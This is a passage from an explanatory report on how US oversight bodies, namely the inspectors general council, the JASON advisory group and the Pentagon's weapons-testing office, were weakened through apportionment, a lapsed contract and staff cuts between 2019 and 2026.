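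Even $8.1 million somewhat overstates the cut, because it includes $3 million the council had planned to spend on data analysis, and the money for that work went to the pandemic committee instead. Excluding data analysis, the council had planned to spend about $19.5 million and could spend $14.4 million, so it lost roughly $5 million, or about a quarter of its normal spending. The loss is similar when measured against the $19.0 million available in fiscal 2025. About half of it is what the council would have spent during the 48 days when it was closed.

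The first release also looks more generous given that it covered only 74 days. Its $4.3 million was slightly more than the fiscal 2025 limits would have allowed for that period. The council's difficulty was the expiry date, because it could not promise trainers or employees anything after January.

Withholding the money did not save the government much either. The unspent money stayed in the fund, and most of it had come from the budgets of inspector general offices. OMB postponed the spending but could not cancel it or give the money to another agency without a new law.

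### Open for three months at a time

In fiscal 2025, OMB divided the council's money by activity, with full-year amounts for operations, training, Oversight.gov and data analysis. In fiscal 2026, it divided the money by quarter. OMB apportions many accounts quarterly, but it usually sets all four amounts at the start.

OMB set the council's quarterly amounts one at a time. OpenOMB shows that OMB provided the second-quarter money in the January revision, four weeks into that quarter and one day before the first release ran out. In March, OMB added money for the third quarter and entered a zero for the fourth. It replaced the zero in June, three weeks before the fourth quarter began.

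An organisation in this position can pay its staff but cannot easily sign a year-long contract. This matters a great deal to the council, which had planned to spend $8.7 million of its $22.5 million on "advisory and assistance services", mostly work by outsiders. CREW compared the council's spending reports and found that the council had committed $8.8 million by the end of January 2025, but only $3.2 million by the end of January 2026. By the end of May 2026 the total was still below $8.8 million, compared with more than $12.7 million a year earlier.

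OMB's limits do not fully explain the gap. They allowed the council about $12.2 million by the end of June 2026, so at the end of May it still had more than $3 million free to commit, though it needed some of that for June. The groups suing OMB believe that several employees left after the money stopped, and a body with 34 posts spends less and organises less when a few people leave. The council may also have been prudently saving money in case OMB closed it again. The uncertainty seems to have reduced its work by more than the limits required.

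The last release, $2.2 million for July to September, would by itself barely have covered the council's planned pay, benefits and rent, which come to about $2.1 million a quarter. The council could generally add money left over from earlier quarters, so it was not about to run out.

Quarterly release has advantages for OMB over closure. When OMB closed the council, two powerful Republicans sent it a letter, and the news covered the council's blank websites. Two senior House Democrats demanded that OMB release the money and its internal records (Garcia and Raskin 2025). A small release for one quarter is much less likely to provoke such a reaction, and OMB can make a new decision every three months without announcing it. There is no evidence that the council weakened a standard or suppressed a complaint to keep its funding, but its leaders must now consider what OMB thinks of them several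 times a year.

Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, proposed taking the inspectors general's money out of OMB's control. She also wanted OMB to have its own inspector general, which it lacks. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and two other watchdog groups sued in federal court in Maryland. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argues that OMB may not defund a body that Congress created, or give it less than its full funding for reasons not found in any statute.

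### The case against the inspectors general

When reporters asked for an explanation, an OMB spokesperson said that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". OMB gave MeriTalk two examples. The first was a House investigation's allegation that the Pentagon's inspector general had misrepresented the timeline of the National Guard's deployment on 6 January 2021. The second was a 2019 report in which the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that political bias had influenced the opening of the Russia investigation. OMB said the accounts given by both inspectors general were misleading and "damaging to President Trump".

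The legislators who closed the technology office in 1995 praised its work, and historians have had to look for a finding that might have provoked them. By contrast, OMB volunteered two such findings in 2025. Officials rarely give such direct evidence that an overseer's findings contributed to a cut. However, OMB's staff had also mentioned a review, and its spokesperson spoke only after the decision was public.

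The examples are weak reasons for closing the council. If an inspector general misrepresented a timeline, that should be investigated, but the council wrote neither of the reports that OMB complained about. The part of the council that OMB funded first was the pandemic committee, whose acting chair by 2025 was Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general in 2019. OMB also shut down one of the few bodies where anyone can formally report a corrupt inspector general.

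The council's own actions had also annoyed the White House. According to American Oversight, its chair wrote to the president's personnel director in January 2025 that the dismissals of inspectors general did not meet the legal requirements. OMB did not cite that letter, so any connection to the funding decision is speculation.

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released in June, provided a much better case against the council. It found that the committee did not always follow its own policies and reviewed many cases late. House Republicans had criticised the committee since 2021 and had asked GAO in September 2024 to examine it. That was a year before OMB withheld the money, so their concern was not an excuse invented afterwards.

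According to Government Executive (2026), the committee received more than 16,200 complaints between 2020 and 2025 and completed 15 investigations. The low ratio is weak evidence of a problem, because people send such committees many complaints that are groundless or that belong elsewhere. The more worrying finding is that a council employee was setting aside complaints as "frivolous" without the review by the council's lawyers that its own policy required. GAO criticized this practice because some valid complaints may never have reached the committee's members.

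The investigations were also slow. The law normally allows 150 days for each one. The House Oversight Committee (2026), summarising GAO's findings in a letter to the council's chair, wrote that none of five investigations completed between October 2020 and March 2025 met that limit. The fastest took 427 days and the slowest more than three years. (The letter's five and Government Executive's 15 presumably come from different sets of cases.) The committee also wrote that some final reports did not reflect the conclusions of the office that investigated.

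Some critics also suspect bias. *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, published by the conservative news outlet The Daily Signal, recounts allegations that the committee selectively pursued Joseph Cuffari, the Trump-appointed inspector general for homeland security, after he criticised the Biden administration's border policies. Slow, poorly documented investigations make such a charge hard to refute, even if it is false.

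Cheryl Mason, who chaired the council by the time of GAO's report, agreed to carry out GAO's recommendations. She attributed part of the trouble to the committee's design, which gives it few permanent staff and rotating members and requires it to borrow investigators from inspector general offices. The committee's chair added that staff cuts in those offices had delayed investigations. The cuts may have delayed recent cases, but GAO's review period ended in March 2025, and the longest delays began well before the cuts. OMB's withholding played no part in those delays.

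### A bill to finish the job

The House Oversight Committee gave the council until 15 July 2026 to send a detailed plan for fixing these problems. On 16 July, the House received a bill to abolish the council, the *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (H.R. 9725; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Supporters cited GAO's report (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*).

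The committee's chair, James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, offered a full replacement text. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (Comer, 2026) would have OMB's director write the standards for inspectors general, settle disputes between their offices and run Oversight.gov. The federal law enforcement training centers would take over the training and receive whatever was left in the council's fund, including money that inspector general offices had paid in for services they never got. Council employees would lose their jobs unless they moved with one of the transferred functions.

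There is an argument for the change. OMB's deputy director is already the council's formal chair, and before 2008 an OMB official led the presidential council that did much the same work. Individual inspectors general would keep their offices and powers. Someone who thinks the council has failed to police its members could reasonably want a clearer line of responsibility.

However, the bill would eliminate the Integrity Committee rather than fix the function that GAO criticised. GAO had recommended better supervision and record-keeping. Comer's rewritten section on the council's duties does not assign anyone else to investigate inspectors general, so it is hard to see how complaints about them would be heard faster.

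Opponents of the bill objected mainly to OMB's role. *Don't Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), one of the groups suing OMB, argued that oversight must stay independent of both the White House and the agencies under review. CREW added that OMB has no particular expertise in audit and investigation standards, and that it had spent most of a year blocking the council work it would now take over. In a letter that POGO (2026) published, 15 former inspectors general and acting inspectors general, who had served under presidents of both parties, asked Congress to reject the bill. Three of them had chaired the council, so they had a stake in its survival but also knew its work better than most.

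The committee approved the bill, which was still waiting for a floor vote in late September. OMB could close the council again without the bill, because the June apportionment covered spending only until 30 September 2026 and the council needs a new one before it can use the $36.4 million assigned to fiscal 2027. It is unclear how much of that money OMB has released.

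## Letting a contract lapse: the JASON advisers, 2019

The Pentagon nearly ended the JASON science advisory group in 2019 by not signing a new contract. On 28 March, three days before the old contract expired, a contracting officer cancelled the competition for its replacement. The Pentagon did not have to win a vote in Congress or withhold money that Congress had provided.

JASON is a group of academic scientists who answer technical questions for the government, mostly about defence. About 20 physicists founded it in January 1960, and the group has chosen its own members ever since. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports that all members had top-secret clearances and that half to three-quarters of their studies were classified. Members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, work from equations and first principles, and stay out of policy. In 2004 they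 earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what they could have made consulting for industry.

JASON's advice can be unwelcome to people with a programme to protect. The Army once wanted a tank-mounted rail gun, a weapon that fires projectiles with electric current. The Pentagon's research office ended the programme after JASON found no realistic way to make the gun small enough. A former State Department official also paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb", and the scientists found fatal flaws in the idea. Congress soon stopped the work, and the official credited JASON with saving at least tens of millions of dollars as a result. Such stories are hard to check because JASON does not track what happens to its studies, and most of them disappear into classified programmes.

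### One contract for many agencies

Professors who meet for a few weeks a year need an organisation to hold their contract, provide secure rooms and manage their clearances, which are hard to keep without a contract. MITRE did this for JASON under a five-year IDIQ contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Agencies placed an order under that contract for each study, and a separate management order paid for meetings and for running the group. An official explained this arrangement to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*.

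Almost any agency could use the contract. JASON worked for the Central Intelligence Agency, the agency that runs spy satellites, the Census Bureau, and the Department of Health and Human Services. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* puts JASON's output at about 15 studies a year. With the shared contract, an agency that had one hard question every few years did not have to find cleared scientists and negotiate a contract of its own.

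It also meant that one office could cut off all the others. The office of the under secretary of defense for research and engineering (the "research office" below) sponsored both the standing contract and the management order. The other agencies were customers with no say in the renewal.

At a hearing on 9 April 2019, Representative Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whether she knew that the Pentagon had ended the JASON contract. The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, had JASON studies in preparation. She said she had heard that "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more.

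### The letter of 28 March

In November 2018 the Pentagon had begun arranging another five-year contract with much the same structure as the old one. It invited bids, MITRE submitted one, and officials expected to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, at 5:01 p.m. on Thursday 28 March, Sharon Hilton, a contracting officer at the Pentagon's administrative arm, signed a one-page letter to MITRE. MITRE had one working day left before the old contract expired that Sunday.

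The one reason Hilton (2019) gave in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* was that the research office had expected to need several studies and now needed only one, on electronic warfare, so a new IDIQ contract "does not make economic sense at this time". The Pentagon would neither extend the management order nor issue another. The order for the electronic warfare study would cover management of that study only, and the scientists would probably work in the Washington area. JASON could still hold its spring meeting, although Hilton acknowledged that the decision would affect the meeting's purpose.

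The official who spoke to Aftergood believed that the Pentagon was offering a stand-alone contract for the one study. But Hilton enclosed with her letter an amendment, for both sides to sign, that would extend the period for placing orders under the old contract, so the standing agreement could have formally stayed open. It would have been little use to other agencies, because without a management order nobody had money to run the group.

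A person who knew the programme well told Defense One that JASON was built to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not operate on one. Secure rooms and security staff cost about the same however few studies it does.

When reporters asked about the decision, Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokeswoman, said that the research office "has not terminated its contract with the MITRE Corporation for JASON studies". This was true, because the contract had reached its end date and the management order was in force until 30 April. Babb later said that after that date the research office would have no contract with MITRE for JASON. MITRE said the letter had "terminated plans for a follow-on JASON contract", and it began to wind down its support.

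### Why non-renewal is easier than termination

If the Pentagon had ended the contract early, it would have used its right to terminate for convenience. The standard federal clause for fixed-price work requires a written notice that states what the government is ending and when. The clause sets no minimum notice period, so termination can take effect the day the notice arrives.

The clause requires the government to pay the contractor the price of finished work, the costs it has incurred on unfinished work plus a reasonable profit, and the expense of winding up, such as settling with subcontractors. The contractor cannot recover the profit it expected to make on the rest of the contract.

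A contractor whose contract lapses gets less than one whose contract is terminated. It has known the end date since it signed, so the government doesn't have to notify it that no new contract will follow. The government pays for the work it has already ordered but not for the contractor's costs of closing down. Hilton thanked MITRE for the "time and resources" it had put into its bid, but an unsuccessful bidder ordinarily bears that cost itself. A terminated contractor can also go to court over its termination payment, whereas one whose contract has expired usually has nothing to claim.

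Non-renewal is also easier to miss. Outsiders have a dated letter giving a reason only because the Pentagon had opened a competition it then had to cancel, and because *Science* magazine obtained the letter.

### The stated reason and the suspicions

Babb defended the decision as making "the most economic sense for the department", but the contract was not expensive. Levinson reports in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that MITRE received $34.4 million under it over five years, just under $7 million a year.

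The research office would have saved less than that, since it was only one of the customers. Levinson's figures list all the spending up to fiscal 2018 as the Pentagon's, but other agencies commissioned studies throughout that period, so their money probably went through the Pentagon's accounts. The research office saved the price of the studies it no longer wanted, plus the overhead, which the House of Representatives later put at $3 million a year. The Pentagon was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering at the time, $9 billion more than the year before, so the overhead came to about $29 of every million dollars requested.

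The economic argument still makes some sense, because an office that wants one study a year has little reason to pay the fixed costs of a service that mostly helps others. But the office could have asked the other agencies to share those costs, or found another sponsor before the contract ran out. Gordon-Hagerty's answers suggest that nobody had asked her agency. The Pentagon also never explained why it needed five years of studies in November but only one study by March.

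Some critics suspected that the Pentagon was tired of hearing bad news. "They were offering the opposite of cheerleading," Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, says in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. He thought the Pentagon might have decided to stop paying for such advice. He and Cooper also noted that the Navy had just abolished its own research advisory committee, which was 73 years old according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*.

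Nobody produced evidence for this. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) called the reason unclear and described Aftergood's view as speculation. The official who had explained the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason either, and the research office refused to discuss it. Russell Hemley, JASON's chair, declined to blame politics, but he was looking for a new government sponsor and had good reason to be tactful. In 2025 OMB named two findings that it resented, whereas no official in 2019 connected the decision to any JASON study. The research office also still wanted one more study from the group, which would be odd if it meant to punish them. However, so many JASON studies are classified that outsiders might never learn of one that had caused offence.

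Others doubted that the loss mattered much. Jill Aitoro, the editor of Defense News, argued in 2019 that the Pentagon could turn to RAND, MITRE's research centers, the National Academies and the laboratories of defence companies, and that JASON could still bid for work. She thought the larger problem was that the Pentagon ignored most of its advisers. A former intelligence official, who saw no hidden motive in the decision, told Defense News that the one JASON study they had seen in more than a decade "didn't really represent reality".

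Aitoro conceded that some of her alternatives to JASON have corporate interests. Finkbeiner notes that the National Academies prefer unclassified work and can take years over a report, and that the Pentagon chooses most of its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry. JASON was free to bid, but that was of little use without an organisation to employ its staff and run its secure rooms.

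### The break with DARPA in 2002

JASON had lost a sponsor before, and the reason is much better documented. Its contract then ran through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Finkbeiner, who wrote a book about the group, reports that DARPA told JASON to accept three people as members, and JASON refused because they did not meet its standards. DARPA replied that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and controlled the contract through which the rest arrived, and that JASON would lose both if it did not accept the three. JASON still refused and gave up the money.

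After many phone calls, the office of the secretary of defense asked officials one level above DARPA to see whether JASON was worth keeping. They thought it was, and the research office took over the contract. Finkbeiner concluded that a government that wants disinterested advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". In 2011 she thought JASON's position seemed secure, but the research office let the contract lapse in 2019.

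DARPA's demand had some basis. A group that chooses its own successors can become narrow, and JASON consisted almost entirely of physicists until the 1970s, when it began to admit other scientists "after some acrimony". By 2011 physicists made up only half of the group. But if an agency can place its own candidates among the people who judge its projects, it may be able to get friendlier advice without cutting their funding.

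Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since set up a very different advisory panel for Project Meridian, a study of future weapons that he announced in September 2026. Its leaders are Newt Gingrich, who as Speaker in 1995 opposed saving the technology office, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. MITRE manages this panel too. *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee* (Obis, 2026) reports that CREW, Public Citizen and POGO have sued to stop the panel, alleging that it meets in secret without legal justification and that many of its members stand to profit from its recommendations. There is no sign that the Pentagon intends it to replace JASON.

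### The rescue

Ellen Williams, JASON's vice chair, told *Science*, in a comment Gizmodo repeated, that the group might disband soon after its spring meeting and never recover. On 25 April 2019, five days before the management order expired, NNSA announced that it would take over the contract until the end of January. It told Defense News that it needed MITRE's services to continue without a gap.

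NNSA had practical reasons to act. One of its three planned studies was on how plutonium ages, which affects how long nuclear weapons remain reliable, and Congress sometimes refuses to renew a weapons programme's funding until JASON has reviewed the programme. An overseer is harder to drop when the law requires its approval than when its advice is merely useful. However, the rescue left JASON dependent on the agency whose weapons work it was about to examine.

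NNSA signed the contract on 6 June, more than five weeks after the Pentagon's last order had expired. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reports that it was worth $5 million over eight months and covered NNSA's three studies. Unlike the Pentagon's contract, it did not let other agencies place orders, although early reports had suggested it would. The National Science Foundation still got a JASON study that year on security risks in basic research, so at least one other agency was able to pay for JASON's work.

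Members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote to the acting secretary of defense on 3 May to ask for a permanent solution for JASON. They suggested NNSA or the Pentagon's acquisition office as possible sponsors, and did not insist that the research office take the group back. Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, agreed that forcing the group on an unwilling sponsor would be pointless.

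Congress followed that approach in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2020, passed in December 2019. The law directed the Pentagon's acquisition office to make an arrangement with JASON. The legislators who negotiated the final text expected a contract like the earlier ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). They also asked JASON for two studies, one on electronic warfare and one on options for replacing a nuclear warhead.

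The Pentagon was slow to comply. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that NNSA had to extend its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked on a new one. This is probably the extension of up to $10.4 million that Levinson dates to January 2020. By then, the Energy Department, NNSA's parent, had become JASON's main funder.

For fiscal 2021 the Pentagon requested no money for JASON, even though the law now required it to keep using the group. The House added $3 million for overhead, which stayed in the final defence authorisation bill, the Federation of American Scientists reported that December. An authorisation provides no money, so Congress had strongly encouraged the Pentagon to fund JASON but had not guaranteed the funding.

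The Pentagon signed a new five-year IDIQ contract with MITRE, the only bidder, in February 2021, 23 months after the old one lapsed. The contract had a ceiling of about $47 million, and agencies could again order JASON studies through it. JASON survived the gap because one customer needed it enough to fund it by itself. A group without such a customer would probably have broken up long before Congress passed its law.

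### The 2026 expiry

The new contract was due to close to new orders on 31 March 2026. By then it had almost reached its ceiling, which can stop work just as an end date can. On 10 March the Pentagon published a notice that it needed to raise the ceiling. It also moved the last date for orders to 27 August. GovContractFinder lists the notice as *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), using the Trump administration's current name for the Department of Defense.

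Agencies still wanted JASON's work. By the summer of 2026, they had committed $46.0 million under the later contract, according to HigherGov's database entry for it, *HQ003421D0010*. That is about a third more than under the contract that lapsed in 2019, although inflation accounts for much of the increase.

On 21 May 2026 the Pentagon's administrative arm posted a notice asking which organisations would like to manage JASON after MITRE's contract ended. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reproduces most of the notice. Only FFRDCs and similar university research centers could reply, because of "the need for unbiased research". MITRE runs several FFRDCs, so this restriction does not obviously exclude it. The manager would have to run at least four meetings a year for about 70 scholars and provide classified facilities. Replies were due on 4 June.

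The government uses this kind of notice to gauge the market, without inviting bids or committing to buy anything. The Pentagon still had to hold a competition and sign a contract in the 12 weeks before 27 August. In 2018 it had allowed about four months for the competition alone.

JASON was nevertheless in a safer position than in 2019. In March the Pentagon had given MITRE a management order worth up to $7.0 million that runs until 28 February 2027 (HigherGov, *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*, 2026). An order placed in time can continue after the contract closes to new ones, so MITRE did not have to stop work in August, although the right to order new studies was about to end. In 2019 Hilton had offered to keep the contract open for orders but let the management order expire.

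The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new contract by early December 2026. Unless it signed one quietly or moved the deadline again, agencies have been unable to order new studies from JASON since late August, while MITRE continues to manage the group and finish existing work.

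## Cutting staff and contractors while the office stays open

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support. The office stayed open. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have it and lists its director's duties, but does not set a staffing level.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads an office of the same name, which judges whether weapons, including those that use AI, work in realistic combat conditions. The armed services run the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans, observes the tests, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on how the weapon performed and whether the testing was good enough to judge its performance.

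### One memorandum

Only Congress can cut an appropriation, but officials can shrink a workforce themselves. They can lay people off, pay them to leave or leave vacancies unfilled, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* points out. (The Partnership is a non-profit that studies the civil service.)

In his memorandum of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. Everyone else would get a layoff notice within seven days, and contractors had to leave in the same period. The office could ask for some contractors back only after 60 days. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in charge.

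The memorandum gave duplication and speed as the reasons. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. Hegseth did not mention any test result. The cut fits his wider policy of accepting a greater chance of buying something flawed in order to get weapons to troops sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes his speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

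He also claimed a saving of more than $300 million a year. Even if each of the 96 lost posts had cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save only $24 million, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other programmes. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees were still asking who had produced the estimate.

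Reports of the cut range from half the office to three-quarters because they start from different totals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 authorised civilian posts were filled. But a defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted only 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. An office of 45 people, civilian and military combined, is slightly under half the size of that 94.

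The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before Congress paused layoffs across the government. It also regained some posts. The table's figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee requested.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
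| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not broken down | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The 37 posts that GAO did not break down were presumably in two directorates that the office abolished, one covering networks, space and missile defence and the other covering strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Cyber assessment had nearly recovered by January 2026, while land warfare still had about a quarter of its former posts.

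### What the remaining staff could no longer do

The office lost the senior executives who had served as deputy directors. Their rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped when they disagreed with the officers running a weapons programme. They had also kept the office steady when administrations changed. Analysts without supervisory rank now do the deputies' jobs alongside their own. The director told GAO he was trying to upgrade those positions.

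Ending contractor support did damage out of proportion to the number of contractors cut, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs an FFRDC, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, DOT&E's analysts lost access to the data for about two months, just as they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left. In early June the institute had not yet dismissed anyone, according to CBS News, but the office could use neither its experts nor the data. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs a data store of its own.

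The office also lost secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. Analysts told GAO they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and electronic warfare was a particular gap. The staffing figures support their account, though they had an interest in getting colleagues back.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that "due to staffing shortages" DOT&E could not observe an August 2025 assessment of the cyber defences of the Pentagon's cloud-based office software. A Pentagon test agency carried out the assessment, and DOT&E planned to review the agency's report afterwards. An overseer who works from the tester's report can still catch weak conclusions, but will have trouble noticing what the testers never tried.

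GAO concluded that such losses raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented flaws. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a flaw the office missed, and it found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

### A shorter list of programmes

DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes it oversees. Between fiscal 2021 and 2024 the list held between 237 and 266 programmes. In fiscal 2025 it fell from 265 to 173, a drop of 35 percent. (POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 removals, including the Army's new rifle, probably because it compared lists from different dates.)

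Some of the removals mean little, because the office was merging entries or dropping programmes that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had cancelled. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and at least one of those decisions looks premature. In July 2025 it dropped a new chemical weapons detector because its development had "stabilized". By the office's own account, the detector had not completed the retesting needed for an accurate evaluation, and the decision on full production was still to come.

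The list of programmes shrank proportionally less than the staff did. In fiscal 2024 the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes, the ratio was almost six per post at 30 posts and just under four at 45.

The biggest gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that lets the services build and field weapons without many of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The low share may predate the cut, since Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of these programmes. But the law does not explicitly put them under the office, and Hegseth had ordered it to drop whatever the law did not require. Analysts told GAO they feared the services could use the fast route to avoid certain requirements for operational and live-fire testing.

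In fiscal 2025 the office still published 43 reports, approved 87 test plans and rejected one. It found only 4 of the 11 systems it could judge (36 percent) to be fully effective in operation, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, so it was still reporting unfavorable results. Eight months of that fiscal year came before the memorandum, so fiscal 2026 will be a much better test of what the smaller office can do.

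### The AI manual and the annual reports

In December 2024, less than six months before the cut, the office issued the Department of Defense's rules for testing military AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual describes four sets of data. Developers train a model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both measure performance in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves so that a model cannot pass just because it has seen the data before. This set must include unfamiliar situations and may include faulty inputs. Testers must then evaluate the model as part of the whole weapon, together with the people who operate it.

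The manual does not cover generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The office promised to add them once test procedures matured. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual as in force, with no changes since 2024.

It is hard to say whether the staff cuts delayed an update, because the office had set no deadline and the science may not be ready. But one of the two abolished directorates had handled both policy and emerging technologies, so it would have been a natural place to do the work. In its annual report, the office promised to overhaul its testing policy and manuals, and said that testing AI requires expertise in software integration and data analytics. It also planned to study how recent cuts had affected the Pentagon's testing workforce.

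DOT&E sent that report to Congress on 13 March 2026, so the smaller staff finished the largest document the law requires of them. CBS News quotes Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubting that 30 people could do all the office's work, "especially the annual report". When the report went to Congress, the office had 45 civilian posts rather than 30, and much of the testing described in the report had taken place before the cut.

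On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure. POGO found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on 17 August, so the removal did little for security but made the reports harder for ordinary readers to find. The reports were unclassified, because the law requires the director to give Congress a version that needs no protection. Another law requires the Pentagon to post online the reports it must send to Congress. POGO has put copies on its own site.

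### Can the services test their own weapons?

Defenders of the cut argue that the services already have test ranges, specialists and test agencies. A former senior defence official argued that these may make up for a smaller DOT&E, according to a summary on the news aggregator Particle News. This argument is partly persuasive because DOT&E never ran most of the tests itself. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* adds that the office can still step in on selected programmes and report to Congress. Quade presented his changes as a way to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, which the Pentagon had traditionally kept separate. Combining them could save time without weakening the results.

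Critics reply that Congress created the office because the services had an interest in passing their own weapons. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to establish an independent tester. A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon wants to start production. Several former test officials told Defense-Aerospace that independence matters most when schedules tighten and production funding is near.

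DOT&E's own figures partly support the critics. In fiscal 2025 it judged the testing of 26 systems and found it fully adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. Many of the shortfalls came from limited test ranges, poor computer models or a lack of data, so they do not prove that the services were protecting their programmes. But without an outside reviewer, the services would have judged for themselves whether their own shortcuts mattered, and the Pentagon might have treated all 26 systems as properly tested.

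The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 said that the services were reducing their own testing capabilities too. If so, the argument for relying on the services is weaker.

### What Congress did

In October 2025, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, warned that the cut endangered oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

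Congress as a whole then acted. Section 904 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide for contracts with FFRDCs. This makes it harder for the Pentagon to say that the office has all it needs. But the section covers only the budget request, so the Pentagon still decides whom to hire.

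In the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law, legislators gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. The office had not reported by May 2026. GAO published its review at the end of June. It made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should name the fast-track programmes and whether the director has enough say over staffing. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor.

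More than a year after the memorandum, the office had a stronger claim to funding but only about a third of its former civilian posts.

### Fewer staff, fewer reports

Inspector general offices have also shrunk while Congress kept their funding fairly steady. In January 2026, for example, legislators were about to give the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general almost $43.3 million, the same as the year before (Bogardus, 2026, *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver*). GAO has ruled on whether an administration may lawfully cut staff in this way, in the case of oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security.

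The best measurement so far is the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), published in July and revised in August. Its researchers used federal personnel data to compare staffing at the inspector general offices of Cabinet departments in December 2024 and on 31 May 2026. The average office had shrunk by 19 percent. The offices' own budget documents had not projected a fall of that size until the end of fiscal 2027, 16 months later. (Government Executive cites a lower figure of about 12 percent from Public Citizen, but that was an earlier count and covered all inspector general employees together.)

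The researchers then counted the reports each office listed in its half-yearly account to Congress. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than it had averaged in 2020–2024. The offices at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments had lost the most staff, between 25 and 31 percent, and their investigative reports fell the most, by 54 to 59 percent. According to the Partnership, a shrinking office drops investigations first because most of them are optional.

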